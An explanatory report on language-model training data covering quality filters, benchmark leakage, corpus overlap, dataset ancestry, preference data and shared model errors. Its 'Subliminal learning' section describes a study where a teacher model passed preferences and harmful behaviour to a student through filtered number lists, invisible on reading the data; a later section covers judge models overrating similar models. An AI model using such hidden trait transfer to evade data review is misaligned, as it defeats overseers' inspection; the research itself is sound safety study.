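FineWeb-Edu did better on academic questions and DCLM on everyday ones, as one might expect from their positive examples and ratings. But these results depend on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' tests, which used a larger model and different evaluation software, DCLM scored 50.8% on MMLU and FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

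These filters handle some kinds of text badly. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the DCLM classifier with a method that picks pages for variety. The model trained on DCLM's choices answered more language questions correctly (50.2% against 48.9%) but was worse at predicting program code. Adding a separate code dataset narrowed the gap in code but did not close it. DCLM's choices still beat a random sample on both measures, so the classifier seems to miss some useful code rather than do harm.

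*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work which found that classifiers may also remove good text in dialect and colloquial language. This would be expected if the examples of good text used to train them were mostly standard written English.

### Leaked test questions

Quality classifiers can also increase benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. For *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, each with its solution, among 99,965 ordinary web documents. They then ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test questions high, though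 less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier, which was trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, did not noticeably favour them.

If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and every leaked question is among them, the questions become 20 times as common in the training data. At DCLM's cut-off of 10%, they would become 10 times as common. Leaked questions probably rank highly because a short question followed by a clear answer resembles the text in OpenHermes 2.5 or r/ExplainLikeImFive.

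Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo for exact copies of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which includes DCLM text. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ranking experiment because the two datasets differ in other ways and some matches were generic phrases.

More leaked test questions do not necessarily inflate a model's scores. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could detect in DCLM's data and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. This is good evidence that verbatim copies did not produce DCLM's gains, although reworded questions could have escaped detection. Godey and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested, including those trained on other data, did better on the questions that appeared in OLMo 2's data.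 Those questions may have leaked into many corpora, or they may be easier.

Models trained without the popular filters may score worse on benchmarks. A language model used as a judge generally preferred text written by an early version of Gaperon to text from rival models, but Gaperon scored worse on benchmarks. Its developers attribute much of this to their filter, though they acknowledge that other training choices may have contributed. They also decided not to remove test questions from their data, partly because they would have to compare their models with rivals whose developers might not have removed them. As long as people judge models by the same benchmarks, developers have a reason to choose filters that favour the same kinds of text.

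## How much do the large training corpora overlap?

Training corpora overlap a lot by some measures and hardly at all by others. C4, mC4-en (the English part of a later, multilingual version of C4) and OSCAR (another multilingual corpus) all come from Common Crawl. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and found 6.8 million web addresses that appear in all three of these corpora, but only 12,854 documents that appear in all three with identical text.

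Some of those pages had probably changed between crawls, and the corpus builders extracted their text in different ways, so the amount of overlap depends on what counts as a match. If two corpora differ in size, the percentage that overlaps also depends on which corpus is the base.

### Matching addresses, texts and phrases

The easiest way to measure overlap is to compare web addresses (URLs). This misses articles that appear at different addresses in the two corpora, and it counts a page as shared even if its text changed between crawls. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares an older and a newer crawl of the web in seven South Slavic languages, and finds that the share of common URLs gives a rough estimate of the share of common text. The same project built both crawls, so the estimate may be less accurate for corpora built by different groups.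 Comparing domains is even less precise, because two corpora can include the same newspaper's site without sharing any articles.

A stricter method is to compare hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short number, and identical documents always get the same one. A single extra space gives a different number, so this method misses many real copies. Elazar and colleagues found no exact matches between S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of it. They also found that C4's documents made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, compared with the roughly 9% expected if mC4-en had contained all of C4. The researchers suspect that formatting differences explain this.

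Comparing n-grams can also reveal a passage that two otherwise different documents both quote. But the most frequent n-grams are a poor guide to content. In both The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and OpenWebText, the most common sequence of ten tokens is a row of dashes. Elazar and colleagues also found that common words appear at similar rates in six of their ten corpora. A trained classifier can still tell the corpora apart, so they aren't interchangeable.

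### How MinHash finds near-copies

Most corpus builders look for near-duplicates with MinHash, a method from 1997. They break each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words or characters. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one page reads "the museum opens at nine on Sunday" and another reads "the museum opens at ten on Sunday". With two-word shingles, each page has six. The pages share four ("the museum", "museum opens", "opens at" and "on Sunday"), and each has two of its own, which makes eight distinct shingles. The Jaccard similarity is 4/8, or 0.5.

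MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity without comparing the full lists. It gives every shingle an effectively random number and keeps only the lowest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. In the example, each of the eight shingles is equally likely to have the lowest number. If one of the four shared shingles has it, both pages keep that number and match. If a shingle that occurs on only one page has it, the other page's lowest number is higher, so the pages don't match. The chance of a match is therefore 4/8. For any two documents, the same reasoning gives |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

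A single comparison shows only a match or a mismatch, so builders repeat it with many hash functions. With 112 hash functions, the two museum pages would match on about 56.

Checking every pair among billions of documents would still take too long. For FineWeb and its multilingual successor, described in *FineWeb2* (2025), Hugging Face split the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and looked for pairs that agree on an entire band. Two documents agree on a given band with probability J⁸, so the chance that they agree on at least one is

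1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

With these settings, the chance that MinHash flags a pair of documents is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 92% at 0.8 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, uses eight bands of eight hashes instead, which lowers the chance at 0.8 to 77%. *Wieszcz-XIX* also reports that MinHash misses matches between a clean transcription of a book and a scan of an edition with old spelling, because the two share so few shingles.

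Similarity also depends on the length of the shingles. With five-word shingles, the museum pages have nothing in common, because every shingle includes the word that differs. In a 1,000-word article, however, changing one word affects only five of 996 shingles. The two versions have a similarity of 0.99, so a builder would normally keep just one, even if the changed word reversed the article's meaning.

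### Why overlap depends on the direction

Jaccard similarity gives one figure for a pair of corpora, but the share of each corpus that appears in the other usually differs. Elazar and colleagues found that half of RedPajama's distinct documents came from C4. RedPajama has about 690 million distinct documents and C4 has 365 million, so RedPajama must contain nearly all of C4. This is expected, because RedPajama was built to reproduce the first Llama's training data, which included C4.

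*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides data for comparing training corpora. Hagar and Bandy collected the URLs in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX, a multilingual corpus that combines mC4 and OSCAR. They also counted pages by domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which shows how the web text was distributed across domains before filtering.

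Hagar's download page, *LLM-training-URLs* (2024), lists 365 million URLs for C4, 968 million for RefinedWeb and 7.18 billion for CulturaX. Even if CulturaX contained every URL in C4, those URLs would be only 5% of its list, and the Jaccard similarity of the two lists would also be 5%. A large corpus can therefore contain all of a small one even when the overlap is a low percentage of the large corpus.

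### Copies from one snapshot to the next

If Common Crawl captures an unchanged page in January and again in June, each snapshot contains one copy. Deduplicating each snapshot separately removes neither copy, so the combined corpus will contain the page twice.

*Olmo 3* reports how common such copies were in the 104 processed snapshots used to build its web corpus. Removing identical documents within each snapshot cut the total by 24%. Removing identical documents across snapshots cut the remainder by 43%, and MinHash then removed 24% of what was left. About 33% of the original documents remained.

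Common Crawl's own statistics seem to contradict this. They show so little overlap in content between pairs of monthly crawls that the figure is close to the method's 1% margin of error. This is probably because Common Crawl compares pages as the web server sent them, so an old article with a new advertisement or date counts as new. Olmo's builders compared the extracted text, and they pooled 104 snapshots instead of comparing two.

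How long pages and sites persist also depends on the unit. In the model by Paris and colleagues, the share of one crawl that reappears in another crawl t rounds later is

κ + (1 − κ) · c · αᵗ.

Here κ is the share in the persistent core, α is the chance that anything outside the core survives a round, and c is the share of survivors that the crawler picks up. For domains in Common Crawl, κ is about 0.4, so roughly 40% of the domains in one snapshot should reappear in another, however far apart the two are. Paris and colleagues also fitted the model to individual URLs in the German Academic Web, an archive that a different crawler collected twice a year. For those URLs, κ was 0.06, α was 0.62 and c was 0.51. By the formula, 36% of the URLs would reappear in the next crawl but only 6% ten crawls later. The two archives differ in more than whether domains or URLs were counted, so the German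 result can't be applied directly to pages in Common Crawl.

Some corpus builders deliberately leave copies in. Hugging Face tried removing near-duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots, which removed 90% of the text from one 2013 snapshot. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on text from the discarded 90%. Hugging Face therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. For FineWeb2, it removed copies across snapshots but recorded how many there had been so that developers could repeat frequently copied pages.

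Other corpus builders save memory by deduplicating in separate parts, which misses duplicates that are in different parts. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, ran one MinHash pass over two versions of RefinedWeb. It removed nothing from the official version but 45% of the documents from their own reconstruction, which they had deduplicated in 16 parts.

Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) found in *Zyda-2* that about 80% of the documents in each of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu were duplicates of others in the same corpus. Zyphra's *Building Zyda-2, a 5 Trillion Token High-Quality Dataset, with NVIDIA NeMo Curator* describes the largest cluster of duplicates in DCLM, about a million near-identical spam pages on whether various websites are safe. Some of the 80% may be false matches, because DCLM's quality classifier gave very different scores to documents in the same cluster. Even so, both corpora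 contain far fewer distinct pages than their token counts suggest.

Repeated copies could make models more dependent on the same pages. A page that stays online for years can enter many corpora, whichever snapshots their builders choose, and may appear several times in each. An error on it would probably reach more models than an error on a page that disappeared after a month.

### Overlap between recent corpora

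Zyphra, an AI company, also measured how much DCLM and FineWeb-Edu overlap. To build Zyda-2, it combined them with two older corpora and looked for near-duplicates across the four. When a document appeared in more than one corpus, Zyphra kept the copy from the corpus it ranked highest. FineWeb-Edu ranked first, so it lost nothing. DCLM, which ranked second, shrank by 13%, from 3.85 trillion tokens to 3.35 trillion.

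That comparison used a larger version of FineWeb-Edu, which includes pages that scored at least 2 for educational value, while the standard version requires at least 3. DCLM's overlap with the standard version is therefore probably below 13%. The low figure is unsurprising, because the two classifiers rarely rated the same pages as good. But the two corpora use different programs to extract text, so MinHash may have missed some shared pages.

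Overlap is higher in some other languages. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) combined five to seven public corpora for each of three languages and removed near-duplicates from the whole collection.

| Tokens, in billions | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing near-duplicates | 300.9 | 307.2 | 130.3 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 177.8 | 167.6 | 76.2 |
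| Of these, in documents found in two or more corpora | 54.1 | 56.0 | 27.1 |
| Share found in two or more corpora | 30% | 33% | 36% |

Alrashed and Orabona write that over 40% of the Arabic tokens are duplicated between sources. The drop from 300.9 to 177.8 billion tokens is 41%, but it includes copies within a single corpus. The last row is a better measure of overlap between corpora. About a third of the distinct text appears in at least two of them.

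The corpora also differ in how much of their text is unique. After deduplication, 94% of ArabicWeb24's Arabic documents remained, compared with 56% of FineWeb2's. Alrashed and Orabona credit ArabicWeb24's processing with finding pages that others discard. However, they kept the first copy of each document they processed, which favours the corpora they processed early.

One filtering method treats a document's presence in each corpus as independent evidence that the document is good. That independence is doubtful, since CulturaX was partly made from mC4 and the two share over 9 billion Arabic tokens. The method still works, as a model trained only on Arabic documents found in two or more corpora scored 0.161 in tests, against 0.154 for one trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single corpus. If many developers filtered their data this way, their training data would become more alike.

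A corpus collected with its own crawler can overlap little with others. *RefinedGAW* (2026) compares a cleaned version of the German Academic Web with three German reference corpora, including the German part of FineWeb2. Around nine in ten documents in the cleaned version had no likely match in any of the three. This is partly because the corpus has a narrow subject, as its crawler starts from the home pages of German academic institutions.

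Comparable figures don't seem to exist for Nemotron-CC or Atlantic-CC. Nemotron-CC would be particularly hard to compare because it contains synthetic text, and a rephrased page can keep every claim in the original while sharing almost no shingles with it.

### What shared documents can't reveal

Two corpora can contain the same mistake without having a document in common. If a news agency gets a date wrong and 50 newspapers rewrite its report, one corpus might include 25 of those articles and the other the remaining 25. MinHash could find no overlap between the corpora, but models trained on either one would still learn the wrong date.

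High overlap doesn't prove that two models learned the same thing. Developers repeat some sources and sample others lightly, so a document in both corpora may influence one model much more than the other.

All these measurements require access to the text, or at least to a list of URLs. Without either, outsiders can't calculate how much the corpora behind closed models overlap with each other or with the public ones.

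## How are fine-tuning datasets descended from one another?

Post-training datasets overlap because their builders reuse one another's work, whereas the overlap among pretraining corpora comes mainly from a shared web archive. Post-training datasets are small enough to download quickly, so someone can make a new one by combining or altering several old ones and publish it under a new name. A wrong answer in an early dataset can then reach models whose developers have never heard of that dataset.

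### Merging, rewriting and distilling

The simplest way to make a dataset from others is to merge them. Open-Platypus combines 11 earlier datasets into about 25,000 questions on science, mathematics and logic. According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), people wrote around 90% of them and language models wrote the rest.

Dataset builders also have language models write new instructions based on old ones. *NEFTune* (2023) describes a short chain of such datasets. Alpaca's builders gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, a small set of sample tasks and had it write more like them, a method called Self-Instruct. The builders of Evol-Instruct then had ChatGPT turn Alpaca's instructions into 70,000 more complex ones.

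In distillation, dataset builders often keep the questions from an existing dataset and replace the answers with those of a stronger teacher model. Two datasets can therefore contain the same questions with different answers, or different questions answered by the same teacher.

Rewriting can make an inherited mistake more convincing. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built the WebInstruct dataset, described in *MAmmoTH2*, by extracting questions and answers from web pages and having language models tidy them and add missing explanations. One question asked which of four sentences did not contain biased language. The answer from the web was a sentence with the word "gypped", which many people regard as a slur against Roma. The model kept this answer and added an explanation that the expression does not directly target a specific group. Yue and colleagues present the result as an example of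 successful refinement.

### The ancestry of OpenHermes 2.5

OpenHermes 2.5, which supplied positive examples for the DCLM quality classifier, was itself merged from other datasets by a builder who goes by Teknium. According to Teknium's *OpenHermes-7B*, the first version had 242,000 entries, mostly written by GPT-4 and taken from open datasets. Version 2.5 has over a million examples, according to Willison's *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*.

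Yue and colleagues list 14 of the datasets that went into OpenHermes 2.5. Many of these have parents of their own:

| Part of OpenHermes 2.5 | Where its questions came from | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems | GPT-3.5 |
| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca | ChatGPT |
| GPT4-LLM | Alpaca | GPT-4 |
| SlimOrca | FLAN, a large collection of older language tasks | GPT-4 |
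| Open-Platypus | 11 datasets, including TheoremQA and ReClor | Mostly people |
| ShareGPT | Users of ChatGPT | ChatGPT |

Alpaca's instructions reached OpenHermes by at least two routes. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in five of these six parts, so developers who fine-tune on OpenHermes are training on OpenAI output even if they have never used those models.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audits

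Tracing a dataset's ancestry is slow because builders document it poorly. For *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 44 popular collections of post-training data, which contained 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they gathered the licences listed in the accompanying paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Annotators then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the software published with it. If they found several, they used the strictest terms. Volunteers also read roughly 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from.

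The three websites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to about 30%. They also judged the websites' entries too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, often because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. The 16% to 29% includes restricted datasets for which a website listed no licence, but explicit errors were also common. The annotators classed 432 datasets as restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face listed 122 of them (28%) as open to commercial use.

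Some of these classifications are disputable. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues counted this restriction as a non-commercial licence. Those terms may not bind people who received the output from someone else.

A missing licence suggests that information about a dataset is easily lost when people copy and repackage it, although the missing licence doesn't itself cause model errors. Mahari and colleagues found that information about the original text sources was often lost in the same way.

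*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), a later and broader audit by the initiative, covered nearly 4,000 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content across all of them came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. Someone who read only a dataset's own licence would usually have missed the restrictions on its sources.

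### A family tree of 430 datasets

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, automated the search for ancestors. They started with 83 influential text datasets, which they chose mainly by downloads, likes and citations. They then used a group of agents, each a language model with instructions for one job, to work backwards in four steps:

1. The system takes a dataset from a queue, checks that it exists on Hugging Face and works out when it came out. It does not trace the parents of datasets from before 2020.
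2. Agents read the dataset's Hugging Face page and follow references to papers, code repositories and blog posts.
3. Other agents infer which earlier datasets the builder used, ignoring any that the text mentions only as tests or comparisons. For each parent, they record how the builder used it, the supporting evidence and their confidence.
4. A final agent merges the results, matches informal names to official ones and deletes links in which the parent is newer than the child. New parents join the queue, and the process repeats.

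People check the links about which the agents are least confident. The result is a graph of 430 datasets joined by 971 links.

The most reused dataset is MATH, a set of competition problems, with 19 direct descendants. GSM8K has 14, and NuminaMath, which descends from both, has 13. The most reused code datasets are TACO (11), APPS (10) and CodeContests (9), all collections of programming problems. Reuse is less concentrated among general-purpose datasets, where the most reused, FLAN, has 7.

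These figures count only direct descendants, so MATH has influenced more datasets than its 19 links show. But a link doesn't show how much of the parent dataset a builder used. One builder may have copied every problem in MATH, while another used a few as inspiration.

Builders also seem to be adding less new material. The graph contains 41 general-purpose datasets from 2024 with no known parents, but only five from 2025. Over the same period, the number of mathematics datasets with parents rose from 18 to 33. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the graph includes only influential datasets and their ancestors, and newer datasets have had less time to become either.

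An earlier version of the graph appears in *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same laboratory. It started with 70 datasets and reached 411, with 941 links. The later graph had 13 more starting points but only 19 more datasets, which would make sense if popular datasets mostly lead back to the same ancestors. The average depth for mathematics datasets changed more, falling from 5.18 generations to 2.92, perhaps because the earlier average covered only leading datasets.

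### Duplicates within one dataset

Merging two datasets with a common ancestor can duplicate examples. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for instance, combines OpenR1-Math-220k with another dataset that already includes it. Li and colleagues counted examples that matched in instruction, input and output, and found that 5.30% of Fast-Math-R1-SFT was redundant. The rate was above 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets and reached 46.48% in open-instruct-v1. A developer who trains a model on such a dataset uses the duplicated examples, including any that are wrong, more often than intended.

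The explanation for the identical examples in open-instruct-v1 depends on the graph, though their count does not. In the graph, open-instruct-v1 inherits data from the Self-Instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca. But Alpaca's builders used the Self-Instruct method to generate new examples with a different model, which would not produce many exact copies. The agents may have mistaken a shared method for shared data. If so, the duplicates have some other source.

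### Where the family tree may be wrong

Another doubtful link leads from OpenHermes 2.5 to WebInstructSub, a version of WebInstruct. Yue and colleagues state that WebInstruct came purely from the web and that they used OpenHermes only afterwards, as additional training data for their models. An agent reading their paper could easily have mistaken OpenHermes for a parent of WebInstruct. Such an error would affect several later datasets, including DeepMath-103K and ScaleDiff-Math, which the graph traces back to OpenHermes through this link.

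The graph also dates FineWeb to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. Since the agents use dates to delete impossible links, a wrong date can make them delete a real parent or keep a false one. FineWeb has 111 parents in the graph, more than any other dataset, but most of these are probably snapshots of a single archive, Common Crawl.

When a builder writes only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents either have to guess how the two are related or record that the first directly includes the second. They can't find a parent dataset that the builder left out. Missing links make datasets look more independent than they are. The private datasets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear.

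### Inherited test questions

A builder can unknowingly add test questions to a dataset by including another dataset that contains them. The best-documented case is Caco-1.3M, a set of mathematics problems and solutions. Lin, Pei and colleagues built it from MATH, DeepScaleR, Big-Math and a set of programming problems (*Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, 2025). They did not include Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad problems, but DeepScaleR contains 79.48% of it and Big-Math contains 57.97%. Li and colleagues searched Caco-1.3M for exact copies and found 1,672 of the 4,406 Omni-MATH problems, or 37.95%.

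Such a high share of exact copies is surprising because Lin and colleagues describe turning the solutions into computer programs, training a model to write more of them, and having a language model write each final question from a program. The published dataset may also contain some of the original questions. Seven people worked on both papers, so Li and colleagues were partly reporting a flaw in their own dataset. Lin and colleagues had not tested their models on Omni-MATH, so the leak does not directly affect their published results.

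The table shows other cases in which Li and colleagues found a test in both a parent and a child.

| Test | Parent | Share of test in parent | Child | Share of test in child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | Open-Platypus | 71% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 62% |
| SciBench (university science) | Open-Platypus | 76% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 66% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | DeepCoder-Preview | 88% | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 45% |

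*The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) also lists TheoremQA as part of Open-Platypus. A developer who knows this can remove the TheoremQA questions. Yue and colleagues removed them before training on OpenHermes because they planned to use TheoremQA as a test.

The doubtful link to WebInstructSub also affects this part of the analysis. Li and colleagues list DeepMath-103K and ScaleDiff-Math as descendants of TheoremQA through that link, but they report no measurement of how much TheoremQA data either contains. A path in the graph is a reason to search a dataset for test questions, but only the search can show whether it contains any.

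Leaks of this kind can distort comparisons between datasets. *OpenDataArena* ranks datasets by fine-tuning the same base model on each and testing the results. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics and third in code, which *OpenDataArena* attributes to the breadth of its sources. But the dataset contains 29% of Omni-MATH and 45% of LiveCodeBench v5, which were both among the tests. Omni-MATH was one of nine mathematics tests, so its leak probably can't explain the dataset's whole lead in mathematics. LiveCodeBench was one of four code tests, so its leak could have had more effect.

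### Preference data

Preference datasets also pass from one developer to another. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, one of the first large ones, in 2022. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Mahari and colleagues counted 161,000 dialogues in it and 82,000 monthly downloads from Hugging Face in September 2023. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so every model trained on HH-RLHF learns from the same noisy choices.

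UltraFeedback, released in 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human judges to score model answers. Its builders took about 64,000 prompts from existing datasets and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. One of those datasets was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues found 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in UltraFeedback.

UltraFeedback is also a clear example of one fault spreading to other developers' models. The data company Argilla noticed in late 2023 that many poor answers had an overall score of 10 out of 10 when they should have had a 1. UltraFeedback's builders later reviewed 2,628 answers that had received a 10. By then, Hugging Face had trained Zephyr, a popular chat model, on the faulty scores. The damage seems to have been small, since a version Argilla trained using recalculated scores did about as well as Zephyr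 on two common tests.

Newer preference datasets still draw on older ones. For Tülu 3, a family of models from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI reused prompts from UltraFeedback but collected new answers and had GPT-4o judge them. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the institute used no judge and instead took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model, assuming the large model's answers would be better. NVIDIA used human judges for HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons released in 2025.

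In 2024, Skywork, a Chinese developer, merged several public sources into a preference dataset. It later removed 4,957 pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a test of preference models. These pairs came from a source with prompts written by a Llama model, which may have memorised the test questions and reproduced them. If so, no dataset's documentation would have revealed the link.

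### A small number of teachers

In the 2023 audit, 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained text written by models, compared with about 13% of the others. Mahari and colleagues report that most of this text came from OpenAI's models. The restricted datasets included many of the newest ones and those with the longest answers.

Dataset builders have since added other teacher models, especially for worked solutions. Several of the 83 datasets that Li and colleagues started with have a teacher's name in their titles. R1-Distill-SFT and Raiden-DeepSeek-R1 are named after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ-LongCoT-130K is named after a Qwen model. If a teacher makes errors on a topic, any model fine-tuned on its output could learn the same errors, whichever base model it started from.

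Builders can reduce this risk in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. Lin and colleagues kept a solution only if its final answer matched the output of a program for the same problem. They then used another model to grade 100,000 examples made with this check and 100,000 made without it. It marked about 7% of the checked answers wrong, compared with 12% of the unchecked ones. For questions about history or medical advice, builders usually have no such test and must rely on the teacher or another model.

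### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that are not visible in its answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

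Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of an ordinary teacher.

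The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, training a Qwen model on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably give it the teacher's preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because OpenAI had started training both from the same initial weights.

Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. Suppose a teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix describing how the outputs on some text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base model and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.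 The step therefore can't move the student's weights opposite to the teacher's change, even if the text consists only of numbers. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

If two developers fine-tune the same open base model on output from a third version of it, both of their models could acquire a trait that neither developer could find by reading the data. Using a different base model offers some protection against hidden traits, but not against ordinary mistakes in that output.

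## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. When two of them miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than if they picked at random. Researchers have also found shared errors in estimation and code review. It is harder to say how surprising this is, because that depends on how often unrelated models would make the same mistakes.

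### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used language models' published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models, most of them open, and 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. They then measured error agreement, the share of those questions on which both models chose the same wrong option.

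If two models both get a question with k options wrong, and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1). This probability is 1/3 on HELM, where questions have four options, and averages 0.127 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten. In practice, when both models were wrong, they chose the same option at an average rate of 0.60 on HELM and 0.423 on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by chance.

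However, random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Suppose that 60% of the people who miss a four-option question choose one particular wrong answer and 20% choose each of the other two. Two of these people picked at random would match with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 0.066 to error agreement, and a shared base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, a shared developer added only 0.022, and accuracy mattered more. According to the regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging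 Face, the same change raises agreement only from about 40% to 45%.

### Model judges and job applicants

When one model grades another, it marks their shared errors as correct. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets the rest of the 100 wrong. If both choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, the judge will give the weaker model 72% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

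In simulations of hiring, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, since all the firms in each simulation were filling the same position.

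When each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers, however, applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the people whom human raters had scored highest. Firms did best when they used the newest models, which made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did but were accurate enough to make up for it.

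### CAPA

Error agreement ignores how confident the models are, and it uses only the questions that both get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which uses every question and the probability that each model gives to each option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

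CAPA calculates the observed agreement on each question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The result is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA then averages this result over all questions.

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options, it is

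ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 70 right. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20, and on 15 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 75 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. If the models had chosen different wrong options on all 20 questions, CAPA would be about 0.17. An older measure called error consistency would be about 0.52 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

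Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both tests, mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

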